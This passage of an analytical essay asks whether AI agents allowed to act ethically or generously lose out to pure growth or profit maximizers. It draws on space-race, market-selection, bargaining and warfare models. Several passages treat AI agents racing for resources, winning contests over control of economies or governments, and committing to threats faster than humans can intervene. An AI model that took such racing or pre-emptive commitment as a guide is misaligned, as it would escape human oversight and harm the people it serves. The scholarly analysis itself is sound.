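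Waiting also makes the agent harder to trust. An agent that plans to fund hospitals after the race behaves just like a growth maximizer until it starts spending, so its developers would have to rely on its stated plans or on their ability to discern its motives. An agent that spends a thousandth of its return on hospitals every period gives up very little and provides some evidence of what it wants, although a growth maximizer could fake this evidence at the same small loss.

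### Expansion into space

People first worked through many of these questions by imagining civilizations spreading among the stars. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future in which agents devoted entirely to growth displace agents that also care about things like art, friendship and leisure. He feared that only global coordination could reliably prevent this. The fear is well founded if caring about these other things slows an agent's growth in every generation, as in the lower rows of the table.

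Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled the race in detail. Colonists land at a star, build up resources there and launch seeds, which are probes that can found new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive.

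Suppose a colony launches a million seeds at moderate speed and one in a thousand survives, so it founds 1,000 new colonies. A neighbour launches a million faster seeds and only one survives, but the colony it founds is ahead of all the others, with untouched stars in front of it. As long as colonies at the frontier can do more than replace themselves, some will give up successors to go faster. Hanson concludes that each colony at the leading edge will have exactly one successor on average, because it will give up all the others it could have produced for speed.

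Over many generations, this leaves the frontier to colonists who care mainly about staying there. *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the universe looks uninhabited, likewise predicts that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long will be outnumbered. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

The conclusion depends on colonists having varied values and on the race lasting for many generations. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave at least a 5% chance that similar assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. Coordination could prevent the race only for a limited time. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, its inhabitants can overtake anyone who breaks away. Once growth there slows and enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, nobody behind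 them can reward or punish them.

The same chapter contains good news for agents with other ends. Hanson points out that colonists can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of their resources at stars far behind the frontier, because selection works only weakly against this. The few colonists left behind could fill the region, as long as whoever holds a star system can defend it. The character of most of the settled universe would then depend on what the early colonists chose to leave there.

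Carl Shulman took this further by comparing locusts with "Eudaimonians", who want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start building. Their probes would need extra instructions for building, but a probe already has to carry a capable AI and an enormous store of technical knowledge, so the instructions might take up only a billionth of its memory and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the locusts by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the difference random accidents along the way would make.

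Shulman grants that even this tiny handicap would be decisive if space went on forever. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the race has an end. Speed becomes less valuable as fewer galaxies are left to claim, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last one they reached.

Bostrom's fear and Shulman's optimism are compatible, because an agent that needs its good life now gives up resources for it every period, while an agent that can wait gives up almost nothing. Shulman's argument therefore applies to agents whose latitude is over what they eventually do with their winnings, but not to agents whose latitude is to spare rivals or wait for permission during the race.

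Even a small loss of resources could matter if the race is winner-takes-all. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups that start together and can see each other's plans. The richer group can aim an equally heavy probe at every target the poorer group chooses and use its extra resources to make each probe faster, so it arrives first everywhere. An agent left with 47% of the resources after an early gift could then lose every galaxy, despite copying its rival's strategy perfectly. The richer group's advantage shrinks if collisions with dust or other physical limits cap both groups' speed. The poorer group can also launch secretly or concentrate on a few targets.

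In Sandberg's calculations, losing time is less of a disadvantage. When probes travel near the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light years. An agent that spent a year getting human approval could catch up by launching a very slightly faster probe, provided its rival didn't use the year to improve its own.

### Whether the agent's values survive

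Some people expect sufficiently sophisticated agents to compete equally hard whatever their values, because each would see that indulging itself now would leave it worse off later. It would therefore compete first and pursue its own ends afterwards. This plan works only if the agent that eventually uses the resources still has the original values. Others reply that preserving those values is a competitive disadvantage, because an agent that welcomes any powerful successor can try out new designs without checking what they value.

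The handicap could be large. Suppose a lineage of AI systems redesigns itself 100 times, once per period, and each redesign has a 1% chance of changing its values. If it never checks for changes, it has only a 37% chance of keeping its original values throughout. If it spends a tenth of its return on checks each period, it keeps its values but ends up with 29% of the wealth it would have had without checking. A growth maximizer can skip the checks more safely, because even if some of its successors lose interest in growth, the ones that still want to grow will soon outnumber them.

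Shulman answers that computers can copy information far more reliably than living things can. A probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any errors, so its goals needn't mutate as genes do. This works for exact copies but not for a redesigned AI, because nobody can yet find the part of a neural network that holds its goals and move it unchanged into a better system. Human history also suggests that strict control of values isn't always an advantage, since the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe.

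The danger should be smaller once technology stops improving, because agents could then copy a finished design exactly. Hanson's model and Shulman's argument are mainly about that late stage. Today, AI developers replace old designs with new ones within months, and each replacement can change what the system values. An agent with latitude would find it hardest to copy a maximizer's strategy and keep its own values while designs are changing this quickly.

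## Markets: when profit maximizers drive out others

Even if no rival can exploit an agent with latitude, the agent may earn less than one that takes every profitable trade. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether firms in that position survive. The market selection hypothesis holds that competition leaves only firms that act as if they maximized profit. If it is true and applies to AI, the purchasing agent that spares a struggling supplier will eventually lose all its clients.

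### From staying solvent to maximizing profit

The idea began as a milder claim in Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), that an economy can select firms that suit its conditions even if nobody running them understands why they succeed. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the drivers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might call them wise.

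In Alchian's account, the economy selects for positive profit, not maximum profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Luck also matters, so a company's long life is weak evidence that it does anything especially well. Alchian borrowed an example in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins all day, and each pair stops when the two players are tied again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing.

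Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes the argument, firms may set their policies by "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but those whose behaviour happens to match profit maximization will prosper and expand. The rest will lose resources unless outsiders keep them going. Unlike Alchian's version, Friedman's doesn't allow an agent with latitude to survive when its rivals are also imperfect.

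In a dissertation finished in 1964, the economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument with simple models of an industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. One is that behaviour persists. A firm that finds the best price by chance this year will probably miss it next year, so it has no good habit for its profits to spread. Another is that the best habit stays the best. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, cite a warning from Winter's later work with Richard Nelson that the ranking of decision rules by profit can change with market conditions. Cutting prices whenever sales fall may be the best rule when factories stand idle and a bad one during a shortage.

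The claim that firms must "maximize or die" has thus been proved for particular models. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, accepts that such proofs exist but argues that they need strong assumptions.

### The bettor with the highest expected wealth goes broke

Alchian's deeper objection was that under uncertainty, a firm can't use "maximize profit" as a guide to action. If one plan has a higher average return and another has a smaller risk of disaster, neither clearly maximizes profit. Markets don't select for maximizing expected profit, which is the usual answer to this problem.

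Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bettor can stake any fraction of their wealth on heads at even odds. Every dollar staked becomes $1.20 on average, so a bettor who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything on every toss. The first tails ruins them, and their chance of surviving ten tosses is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

Someone who stakes a fixed fraction f has a long-run growth rate per round of

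0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 20%. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956. The table shows what happens to $100.

| Share staked each round | Average wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 | 1.5% |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 2.0% |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | −0.2% |
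| 100% | $619 | $0 | Ruin |

The $619 in the last row is almost entirely fictional, since it comes from a 0.6% chance of holding $102,400.

This result counts against an AI that takes literally an instruction to maximize its client's expected profit. It gives less support to latitude, because the bettor who stakes 20% is also a maximizer, but of the expected logarithm of wealth. Given enough rounds, that bettor will almost surely overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction.

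How much an agent loses by departing from the best policy depends on how it departs. A slightly more cautious agent that stakes 18% instead of 20% gives up only about a hundredth of its growth rate, because the growth rate barely changes near the best stake. But with an edge this small, a generous agent that gave away 2% of its wealth every round would lose all of its growth.

### Why firms that pay out the most profit fail

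Dutta and Radner (1999) reached the opposite conclusion from Friedman's in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model, a firm that maximizes profit is almost certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that don't maximize can survive forever.

Whether a profit maximizer survives depends on how profit is defined. If profit meant earnings, a profit maximizer would keep all its money to avoid bankruptcy, and its investors would never receive anything. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the expected value of what the firm pays out, with later payments discounted. Keeping money protects the firm against a run of losses but delays payment to its owners. Once reserves reach some threshold, extra protection isn't worth the delay, so a profit maximizer pays out everything above it. Its reserves can never grow past that threshold, and eventually a run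 of losses will be long enough to use them up.

A profit-maximizing firm can last a long time before it fails. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. At an interest rate of 5%, the profit-maximizing threshold is about $84 million, and a firm with full reserves lasts about 120 years on average. At 10%, the owners are less willing to wait for their money, so the threshold drops to about $57 million and the average lifespan to about 28 years.

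Now suppose the firm pays out a fixed amount each year that is less than its average earnings. Its chance of never going bankrupt is

1 − exp(−2 × (average earnings − payout) × reserves ÷ variance of earnings).

With $50 million in reserves and a payout of $6 million a year, that chance is 63%.

Dutta and Radner show that investors can still be willing to fund such a firm, provided the best firms can return more than the market requires. Suppose an unusually productive firm could return $1.50 in value for each dollar invested, while investors can get only $1.20 elsewhere. Its manager can pay them 80% of what a profit maximizer would have paid out, which matches the $1.20, and keep the other 20% in the firm. If every generation of new firms includes a few like this, the permanent survivors accumulate while profit maximizers enter and fail, and the maximizers' share of all firms falls toward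 zero.

An agent with latitude gets only part of this benefit, because money spent on a hospital leaves the firm just as money paid to investors does. If the firm above pays investors $6 million and gives away another $2 million, its chance of lasting forever falls from 63% to 39%. That is still better than certain failure, but a firm that pays out nothing and gives nothing away has the best chance, 92%. Hoarding therefore works best in this model, and it is closer to what a growth maximizer does than to what people hoped latitude would bring.

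The model's result also concerns how many firms survive rather than who holds the wealth. When a profit-maximizing firm fails, its owners still have a century of payouts to invest in new firms. Takeovers, a case Dutta and Radner leave open, could weaken the result further, since a buyer might acquire a firm with large reserves and pay out those reserves.

In the exception that matters most for AI, anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Dutta and Radner find that Friedman's argument then holds, because investors would put all their money into profit-maximizing copies of that firm. Any delay in copying, however short, lets some other firms get funded. Copying an AI model takes minutes, far less than copying a car factory, but a business built on the model also needs chips, customers and licences, which take time to get.

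### Rivals that all make the same choice

Profit maximizers can also fail together. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, imagines two ferries, one sound and one leaking. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while confused passengers end up on both. If the sound ferry happens to sink, all the rational passengers drown and some of the confused ones survive.

In the repeated version, firms choose between two technologies every period, and those that choose the wrong one go out of business. Suppose the better technology wins 98% of the time. Firms that always choose it have a 13% chance of lasting 100 periods, because they all fail the first time it loses. A group whose members each choose it 90% of the time always has some members that chose the winning technology.

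That last step assumes an unlimited number of firms. The less careful firms individually fail much more often. Without replacements, a group of 1,000 would shrink to about one after 56 periods. They outlast the maximizers only if the survivors can replace the firms that fail.

The worry about identical choices applies to AI, since thousands of copies of one trading model will tend to make the same mistake on the same day. But copies of an agent that is permitted not to maximize would share their mistakes too, and a clever maximizer that owned all the copies would deliberately have a few of them choose differently. Diversity helps prevent shared mistakes, and permission not to maximize provides it only if different agents use that permission differently.

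### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley's 2002 model comes closer to supporting Friedman. In it, firms grow only by reinvesting what they earn, and firms that maximize profit drive out equally patient rivals that consistently earn less. If the owners differ in patience, survival depends on the discount factor (how much an owner values next year's consumption compared with this year's) multiplied by the return on investment. Suppose a maximizer earns 12% and its owner has a discount factor of 0.90, while a less ruthless firm earns 8% and its owner has a discount factor of 0.96. The products are

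0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 and 0.96 × 1.08 = 1.037,

so the less ruthless firm drives out the maximizer.

A neater result covers complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays $1 if tomorrow's coin lands heads. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, worked out who survives in such a market when total income stays within fixed bounds. In the simplest case, where the same kind of random event repeats independently, each agent has a survival index:

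ln(discount factor) − error of beliefs.

The error is the relative entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is the logarithm of the ratio of true to believed probability, averaged over outcomes using the true probabilities. It is zero if the beliefs are right. If an agent has a lower index than some rival, its share of consumption shrinks toward zero.

All agents face the same prices, and each buys more claims on events it thinks likely and fewer on dates it cares less about. An agent that repeatedly gives low probabilities to what happens therefore buys too little of what pays off. Its position relative to a rival is multiplied each period by the ratio of their discount factors times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. These effects compound, so even a small average difference eventually decides which agent prevails.

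If two agents have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the logarithms of those factors differ by about 0.0105. If both agents have accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, and they start with equal consumption, the less patient agent's share of consumption falls to about 26% after 100 periods. But if the events are tosses of a fair coin and the more patient agent thinks heads has a 57% chance, its error almost exactly cancels the advantage of its patience. If it thinks the chance is 60%, the error outweighs that advantage and the less patient agent wins.

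The formula doesn't depend on what the agents buy. An agent that spends a twentieth of its wealth on hospitals survives just as well as one that spends a twentieth on yachts. Spending a larger share than rivals do hurts an agent's survival, so the dangerous rival is again a growth maximizer, whose discount factor could be close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, the maximizer could believe that a fair coin had almost a 65% chance of landing heads and still outlast an agent with accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95.

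Real economies break the assumptions in several ways. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that if total income grows without limit, the less risk-averse agent survives, other things being equal. In some of the paper's cases where agents learn from public information, an agent that wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise outlasts one that trusts it far too much.

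Incomplete markets are a bigger problem for the claim that profit maximizers drive out others. Nobody can buy insurance against every new product a rival might release, and without such contracts, investors with wrong beliefs may never lose their money to better-informed ones. Blume and Easley give examples in which mistaken investors grow richer and keep unprofitable firms running by repeatedly investing in them. This can happen when investors save more because they overestimate their returns.

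The formula also doesn't cover the purchasing agent's problem, because it describes investors who all trade at the same prices, while the purchasing agent accepts a worse price than it could have had. The evidence on firms with costly preferences is more useful for that kind of loss.

### Whether competition removes costly ethics

The best-studied costly preference is employers' prejudice against groups of workers. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) describes prejudiced employers as acting as if workers from a group they dislike cost more than they do. Suppose men cost $50,000 a year and equally productive women cost $40,000. An employer who mentally adds 30% to women's wages treats them as costing $52,000 and hires men. An unprejudiced competitor hires women, saves $10,000 per worker and can expand by charging less. With enough such competitors, the prejudiced firms must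 change, shrink or accept lower profits.

Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found support for this in a 2001 study of American banking. From the 1970s on, states removed rules that had protected banks from competition. Men's wages in banking then fell by about 12%, while women's fell by about 3%, and women's share of managerial jobs rose. The protected banks seem to have shared their extra profits mainly with men, and competition reduced those profits.

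Selection by bankruptcy may be much slower. Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske reported in 2002 that among American factories with market power, those that employed relatively more women were more profitable, as Becker's theory suggests. But over five years they found little evidence that the less profitable factories grew more slowly or that employers that didn't discriminate bought them out. A firm with some protection from competition can apparently afford a costly preference for quite a while.

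The mechanism in Becker's story, which economists usually tell as good news, also works against kindness. William Baumol made this argument about contestable markets, which firms can enter and leave without losing any investment, in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1991), written with Sue Anne Batey Blackman. Suppose a company makes a product for $100 and spends another $2 per unit on cleaning up a river, so it has to charge at least $102. A newcomer that skips the cleanup can charge $101, take the customers and leave again if prices fall. Even if the company is the only seller, it can't afford the cleanup, because the threat of entry keeps its price below $102. Baumol's solution was to change the rules for everyone, for example by taxing pollution, so that the cleaner firm no longer has higher costs.

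Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to unethical conduct in a 2004 article, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* If children work for less than adults, an employer who refuses to hire them has higher costs than competitors who do, and may have to hire children too or close. A firm that refuses to pay bribes faces the same disadvantage when bribes lower its competitors' taxes or customs duties. Shleifer argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition would produce even among employers who dislike it.

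Shleifer was more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and for governments that enforce it. He may well be right about child labour, but that change took generations, and the ethical employers who closed in the meantime did not reopen. Such a slow process would do little for an AI developer facing a rival this year.

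Shleifer's examples mostly involve moral constraints, whereas an agent with latitude can stop being generous when competition requires it and resume when competition allows. Baumol's argument therefore implies that such an agent would rarely use its latitude in contestable markets, not that it would disappear. Even if the agent survived, it might be of little benefit to people who wanted its restraint.

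### AI agents that trade for clients

Three conditions make these results harsher, and each could apply to AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate for someone else.

The first is thin margins. Suppose parts make up half of a manufacturer's costs, and its purchasing agent, out of kindness, pays 2% more than it has to on a tenth of them. Total costs rise by 0.1%. If the manufacturer's profit margin is 10%, this reduces its profit by less than 1%, and hardly anyone will care. If the margin is 0.5%, it reduces profit by about 20%.

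Free entry matters because it makes margins thin. A company that sells a purchasing agent may face dozens of competitors that rent similar models and can enter the market in weeks. This is close to Baumol's contestable market, at least for standard tasks. Entry is harder where an agent needs a licence, a record of safe operation or years of a client's private data, so sellers in those markets can more easily give up some profit for moral reasons.

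The last condition is that customers can't see how an agent behaves. A client sees what the agent paid for the parts but usually not whether it lied to the supplier to get that price, so an honest agent that paid more just looks expensive. Becker's and Baumol's mechanisms would both operate in such a market, unless some buyers wanted restraint and could verify it.

Selection also works more slowly when results are noisy. Suppose an investment agent with latitude earns on average one percentage point a year less than a rival, and the yearly gap between their returns has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gap would take about 400 years to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough test for a real difference. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which selection over time can even work against the most skilled firms,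 because luck persists and is occasionally extreme.

Overpayment by a purchasing agent would be much easier to detect. If the agent pays 2% more than a rival for similar parts, and the price gap varies by 10 percentage points from one purchase to the next, about 100 purchases are enough to detect the difference by the same test. A large company could make that many in a morning, and a developer with thousands of clients could compare two versions of the agent almost at once. Simulated markets of AI agents allow even quicker comparisons.

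These models mostly assume that rivals don't respond to the kind of agent they face. That assumption fails when a few large firms dominate a market. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm in such a market can outlast profit maximizers by accepting a loss that causes them a larger one.

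## Bargaining and conflict: when not maximizing helps and when it is a weakness

Schaffer's result needs a market with few firms, because one firm's output doesn't noticeably change another's profits when there are many. In a market with few firms, and in bargaining or war, agents also respond to the kind of rival they think they face. A reputation for not maximizing can therefore earn an agent more than maximizing would, or it can lead rivals to take advantage of the agent.

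### A firm that commits itself

Suppose two AI agents each run a firm that makes the same product at no cost. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both maximize profit, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Neither can gain by changing only its own output, since producing 3 or 5 while the other produces 4 earns only 15.

Now suppose one agent has visibly committed to producing 6 whatever happens. Its rival's best response is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, and the committed agent earns 18 while its rival earns 9. The committed agent isn't maximizing profit, because against a rival producing 3 it could earn 20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5. But if it were willing to make that cut, its rival would have no reason to stop at 3.

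Selection on relative success rewards aggression even when the rival doesn't respond. If one firm raises its output from 4 to 6 and the other stays at 4, the price drops to 2 and they earn 12 and 8. Both earn less than the 16 they each earned before, but the aggressor earns more than its rival and wins if the less profitable firm closes first. Schaffer calls such behaviour spiteful.

| Firm A | Firm B | Price | A earns | B earns |
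|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit, produces 4 | Maximizes profit, produces 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Committed to 6 | Maximizes profit, produces 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Produces 6 | Stays at 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Committed to 6 | Committed to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Produces 3 by agreement | Produces 3 by agreement | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Whether spite helps a firm depends on who else is competing. Suppose there are a thousand such markets, and investors move their money to whichever firms earn the most. The aggressor earns 12 and its rival earns 8, but firms in the other 999 markets earn 16 and will outgrow them both. Spite is therefore a bigger danger among a few AI developers that mainly compete with one another than among thousands of small sellers.

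Aggression can also be a mistake when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms share 24 customers, and each firm's number of customers is 12 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Two profit maximizers charge 12 and earn 144 each. If one firm visibly commits to charging 18, its rival's best price is 15. The first firm keeps only 9 customers but earns 162, because its rival has raised its price too. The rival earns 225. The first firm therefore earns more than before but less than its rival, which is good enough if it wants to fund hospitals but bad if the two firms are fighting for control of the market.

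### Which preferences survive

An agent's preferences can commit it in the same way a contract would. An agent that overestimates demand, or likes high output, will produce 6 without a contract. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, trace this idea to Thomas Schelling (1960). They ask which preferences spread if agents act on what they prefer but multiply according to what they actually earn.

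Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992 with a simple two-player game. They showed that a taste for reciprocity can be evolutionarily stable if players know each other's preferences. This means that if a few agents of another type enter the population, it returns to its former make-up. In haggling, for example, an agent known to reject unfair offers, even at a loss, will get better offers than one known to accept any gain.

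Heifetz and colleagues explain such results by separating a preference's direct effect, through the agent's own choices, from its indirect effect, through its rivals' responses. Suppose one of the two producers overestimates the price by 0.3 and the other knows this. The first raises its output from 4 to 4.2, and the second cuts back to 3.9. If the second had stayed at 4, the first would have lost 0.04 by producing too much. But the second's cut raises the price by 0.1, which earns the first an extra 0.42 on its 4.2 units. A small bias reduces the agent's payoff very little directly, because the agent stays close to its best choice, while the change in its rivals' behaviour can raise that payoff by much more. Heifetz and colleagues report that in almost every game, some amount of almost any kind of bias is profitable.

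The direction of the profitable bias depends on three signs:

effect of the rival's action on the agent × rival's response to the agent's action × effect of the bias on the agent's action.

The bias spreads if the product of the two effects is positive. When firms choose quantities, a rival's extra output hurts a firm, and the rival cuts its output when the firm produces more. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive, and an aggressive bias toward producing more spreads. When firms choose prices, a rival's higher price helps a firm, and the rival raises its price when the firm does. Both effects are positive, so a soft bias toward charging more spreads.

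The advantage shrinks as more firms acquire the bias. In the first market, selection continues until every firm overestimates the price by 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns about 11.5, less than the 16 each would have earned if none had the bias.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reach the more optimistic conclusion that a stable outcome must be efficient if agents can see each other's preferences. Here, that means each firm produces 3 and earns 18. The results differ because Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference, while the 11.5 comes from allowing only errors about the price. Under their assumption, a few newcomers could produce 4.8 against the existing firms and 3 against each other. They would earn as much as everyone else in most markets and more when they met each other, so they would spread.

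Most of these benefits disappear when preferences are hidden. If the second producer doesn't know that the first overestimates the price by 0.3, it stays at 4. The first then produces 4.15 and earns about 0.02 less than it would by producing 4, so profit maximizers outgrow it. Dekel and colleagues show that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. When preferences are sometimes visible, selection leaves a smaller bias than when they are always visible. If rivals can see a firm's bias in half of their dealings and otherwise assume it is average, the remaining bias is about 1.3 instead of 2.4. If they can see it in a tenth of their dealings, it is about 0.26.

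Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that restraint can survive even when preferences are hidden, provided agents meet their own kind more often than by chance. The surviving agents give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and that weight equals the extra probability of meeting their own kind. At a weight of 0.2, each producer produces 3.75 units instead of 4 and earns about 16.9 instead of 16. If meetings are random, the weight is zero and the agents maximize their own earnings.

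AI agents may be easier to predict than people, because a rival can question a public model thousands of times to learn when it backs down. But a developer can retrain the model overnight, so the model's preferences are a weak commitment. If the firm that promised to produce 6 would actually adjust to whatever its rival did, the rival could commit to 6 itself and leave the firm with a profit of 9. Moral options have a similar weakness, since they permit restraint without requiring it. A competitor can't rely on an agent with such options to keep its price at 18 unless the agent has adopted a rule about prices and kept to it for a while.

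### Readiness to yield

Latitude looks most like a weakness when two agents want something that only one can have. John Maynard Smith and George Price studied such contests among animals in 1973, and the simplest version is now called the hawk-dove game. In this game, hawks always fight, while doves share with other doves and give way to hawks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and the loser of a fight loses 10 points.

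- **Two hawks** each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3.
- **A hawk and a dove** get 4 and 0.
- **Two doves** get 2 each.

If 40% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The mixture is stable because hawks do worse than doves when they become more common and fight each other more often, and better when they become rarer and meet more doves.

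So agents that always yield (doves) can survive among agents that never do (hawks), and even outnumber them. But the doves' influence is smaller than their share of the population. When 60% of agents are doves, hawks win 64% of the prizes, because doves get a prize only when they meet another dove and share it. Doves do as well as hawks on average only because they avoid injuries. If the prizes are power stations and chip factories, the doves would control about a third of them despite being the majority.

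Doves also survive only if losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. If the prize rises to 12 while the harm from losing stays at 10, two hawks average 1 each, more than the 0 a dove gets against a hawk. Hawks then take over completely, and everyone averages 1, whereas a population of doves would have averaged 6. Contests over lasting control of an economy or a government could easily be like this, since the expected prize might exceed the harm from any fight.

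An agent can also yield selectively, fighting for what it already holds and giving way over what someone else holds. Suppose each agent is the holder half the time, the prize is worth 4, and a fight does 10 in damage. Two agents that follow this rule never fight and average 2 each. A hawk that enters their population gets 4 when it is the holder and −3 when it isn't, for an average of 0.5, and a dove averages 1. The rule is stable against both as long as everyone can tell who holds what and a fight does more damage than the prize is worth. An agent with latitude can naturally follow this rule by declining to take a weakened competitor's customers while still defending its own.

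### Threats and races to commit

A readiness to yield can make threats profitable. Suppose a rival spends 1 on preparing a cyberattack that would cost an agent 20, and demands 5 to call it off. Carrying out the attack would cost the rival another 3. If the agent gives in with probability q and the rival always attacks after a refusal, the rival's expected gain is

5q − 3 × (1 − q) − 1 = 8q − 4.

The threat is profitable only if the agent gives in more than half the time.

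An agent that maximizes its own resources one decision at a time will give in to any threat it believes if giving in loses it less than the attack would, say 5 instead of 20. An agent that maximizes the impartial good this way will also give in, because payment transfers resources while an attack destroys them. Moral options are an advantage here. Under Scheffler's rule with M = 10, an agent that would lose 5 by paying may refuse if refusing leaves the world no more than 50 worse off. If rivals learn that it refuses most such demands, they have no reason to make them. A maximizer that cares about its reputation can adopt the same policy, but it must be able to stick to it when an attack is imminent.

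Scheffler's rule doesn't help against very large threats. If the rival could do 1,000 units of damage, the damage from refusing would exceed the limit and the agent would have to give in, unless it also counted the later threats that giving in would encourage.

If commitments are profitable, agents will want to make them before their rivals do. Each of the two producers would like to be the first to commit to producing 6, but if both commit, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In 2019 Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem. An agent that stops to think may find that its rival has already committed, so each has a reason to bind itself before it understands the consequences. AI agents could make the problem worse by committing within seconds, before any human could intervene.

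Not every firm has to race to commit first. Suppose some firms always commit to producing 6, and the others respond to what their rivals do. Two responsive firms earn 16 each, a committed firm and a responsive one earn 18 and 9, and two committed firms earn nothing. This is another hawk-dove game. The mix is stable when 2 in 11 firms are committed, and both types then average about 14.7. An agent that lets its rival commit first earns half as much as the rival, but if both committed, neither would earn anything.

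Conditional commitments can do better still. Suppose each agent commits to producing 3 if the other has made the same commitment, and 6 otherwise. Each then earns 18, and neither can exploit the other. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2014 that simple programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in roughly this way. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will keep such a commitment, so today's AI agents would have to rely on contracts, records of past behaviour or outside monitors.

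### Whether defenders have the advantage

Yielding less often is of little use to an agent that can't defend itself. Growth maximizers have no reason to keep a treaty, so Carlsmith worries that if a small defence can't stop them, everyone else will have to build up arsenals. He is surprised by how confident some people are that defenders will have the advantage in space.

One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, so that doing nothing about growth maximizers would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The reader's main reason was that whoever reaches a star system first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker has to send its forces a very long way. Someone in the same discussion countered that the most efficient giant structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, so defenders would have to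 choose between efficiency and safety.

How much wealth an agent needs to defend itself depends on the size of this advantage. If an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the defender to win, an agent with one eleventh of the combined resources, about 9%, can hold out against a rival with the rest. The agent that spends a tenth of its return every period would be safe after 100 periods, when it has 29% of the resources, but vulnerable after 290, when it has 7%. If attacking were a hundred times as expensive as defending, 1% would be enough.

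The AI researcher Beren Millidge examined an extreme case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Two equally strong civilizations, each able to use the energy of a whole galaxy, fight across 2.5 million light years. The podcast host Rob Wiblin later explained Millidge's analysis weapon by weapon:

- **Lasers** give no warning, but they can't change course. By the time a beam arrives, the information used to aim it is 5 million years old, so it can hit a star or a planet but not a habitat that keeps moving at random.
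- **Missiles** can steer. At 90% of the speed of light, however, they arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender only has to push them slightly off course.
- **Invasion fleets** must slow down at their destination, which makes them easy to see, and they arrive millions of light years from their supplies.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain, unless the defender is young or unprepared. An attacker might still go ahead if it hated the other side enough to accept the loss. Wiblin adds that even a paperclip maximizer would end up with more paperclips by developing and defending its own galaxy than by invading the next one.

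*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, accepts Millidge's conclusion but disputes much of the physics. For example, over 2.5 million light years, a laser beam from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread across tens of millions of kilometres, far too widely to focus on one habitat. Millidge's error on this point made attack look easier than it is. A more serious objection is that Millidge assumed two equal sides. If the outcompetition argument is right, the sides will be unequal, because agents with latitude will already have fallen behind by the time anyone attacks.

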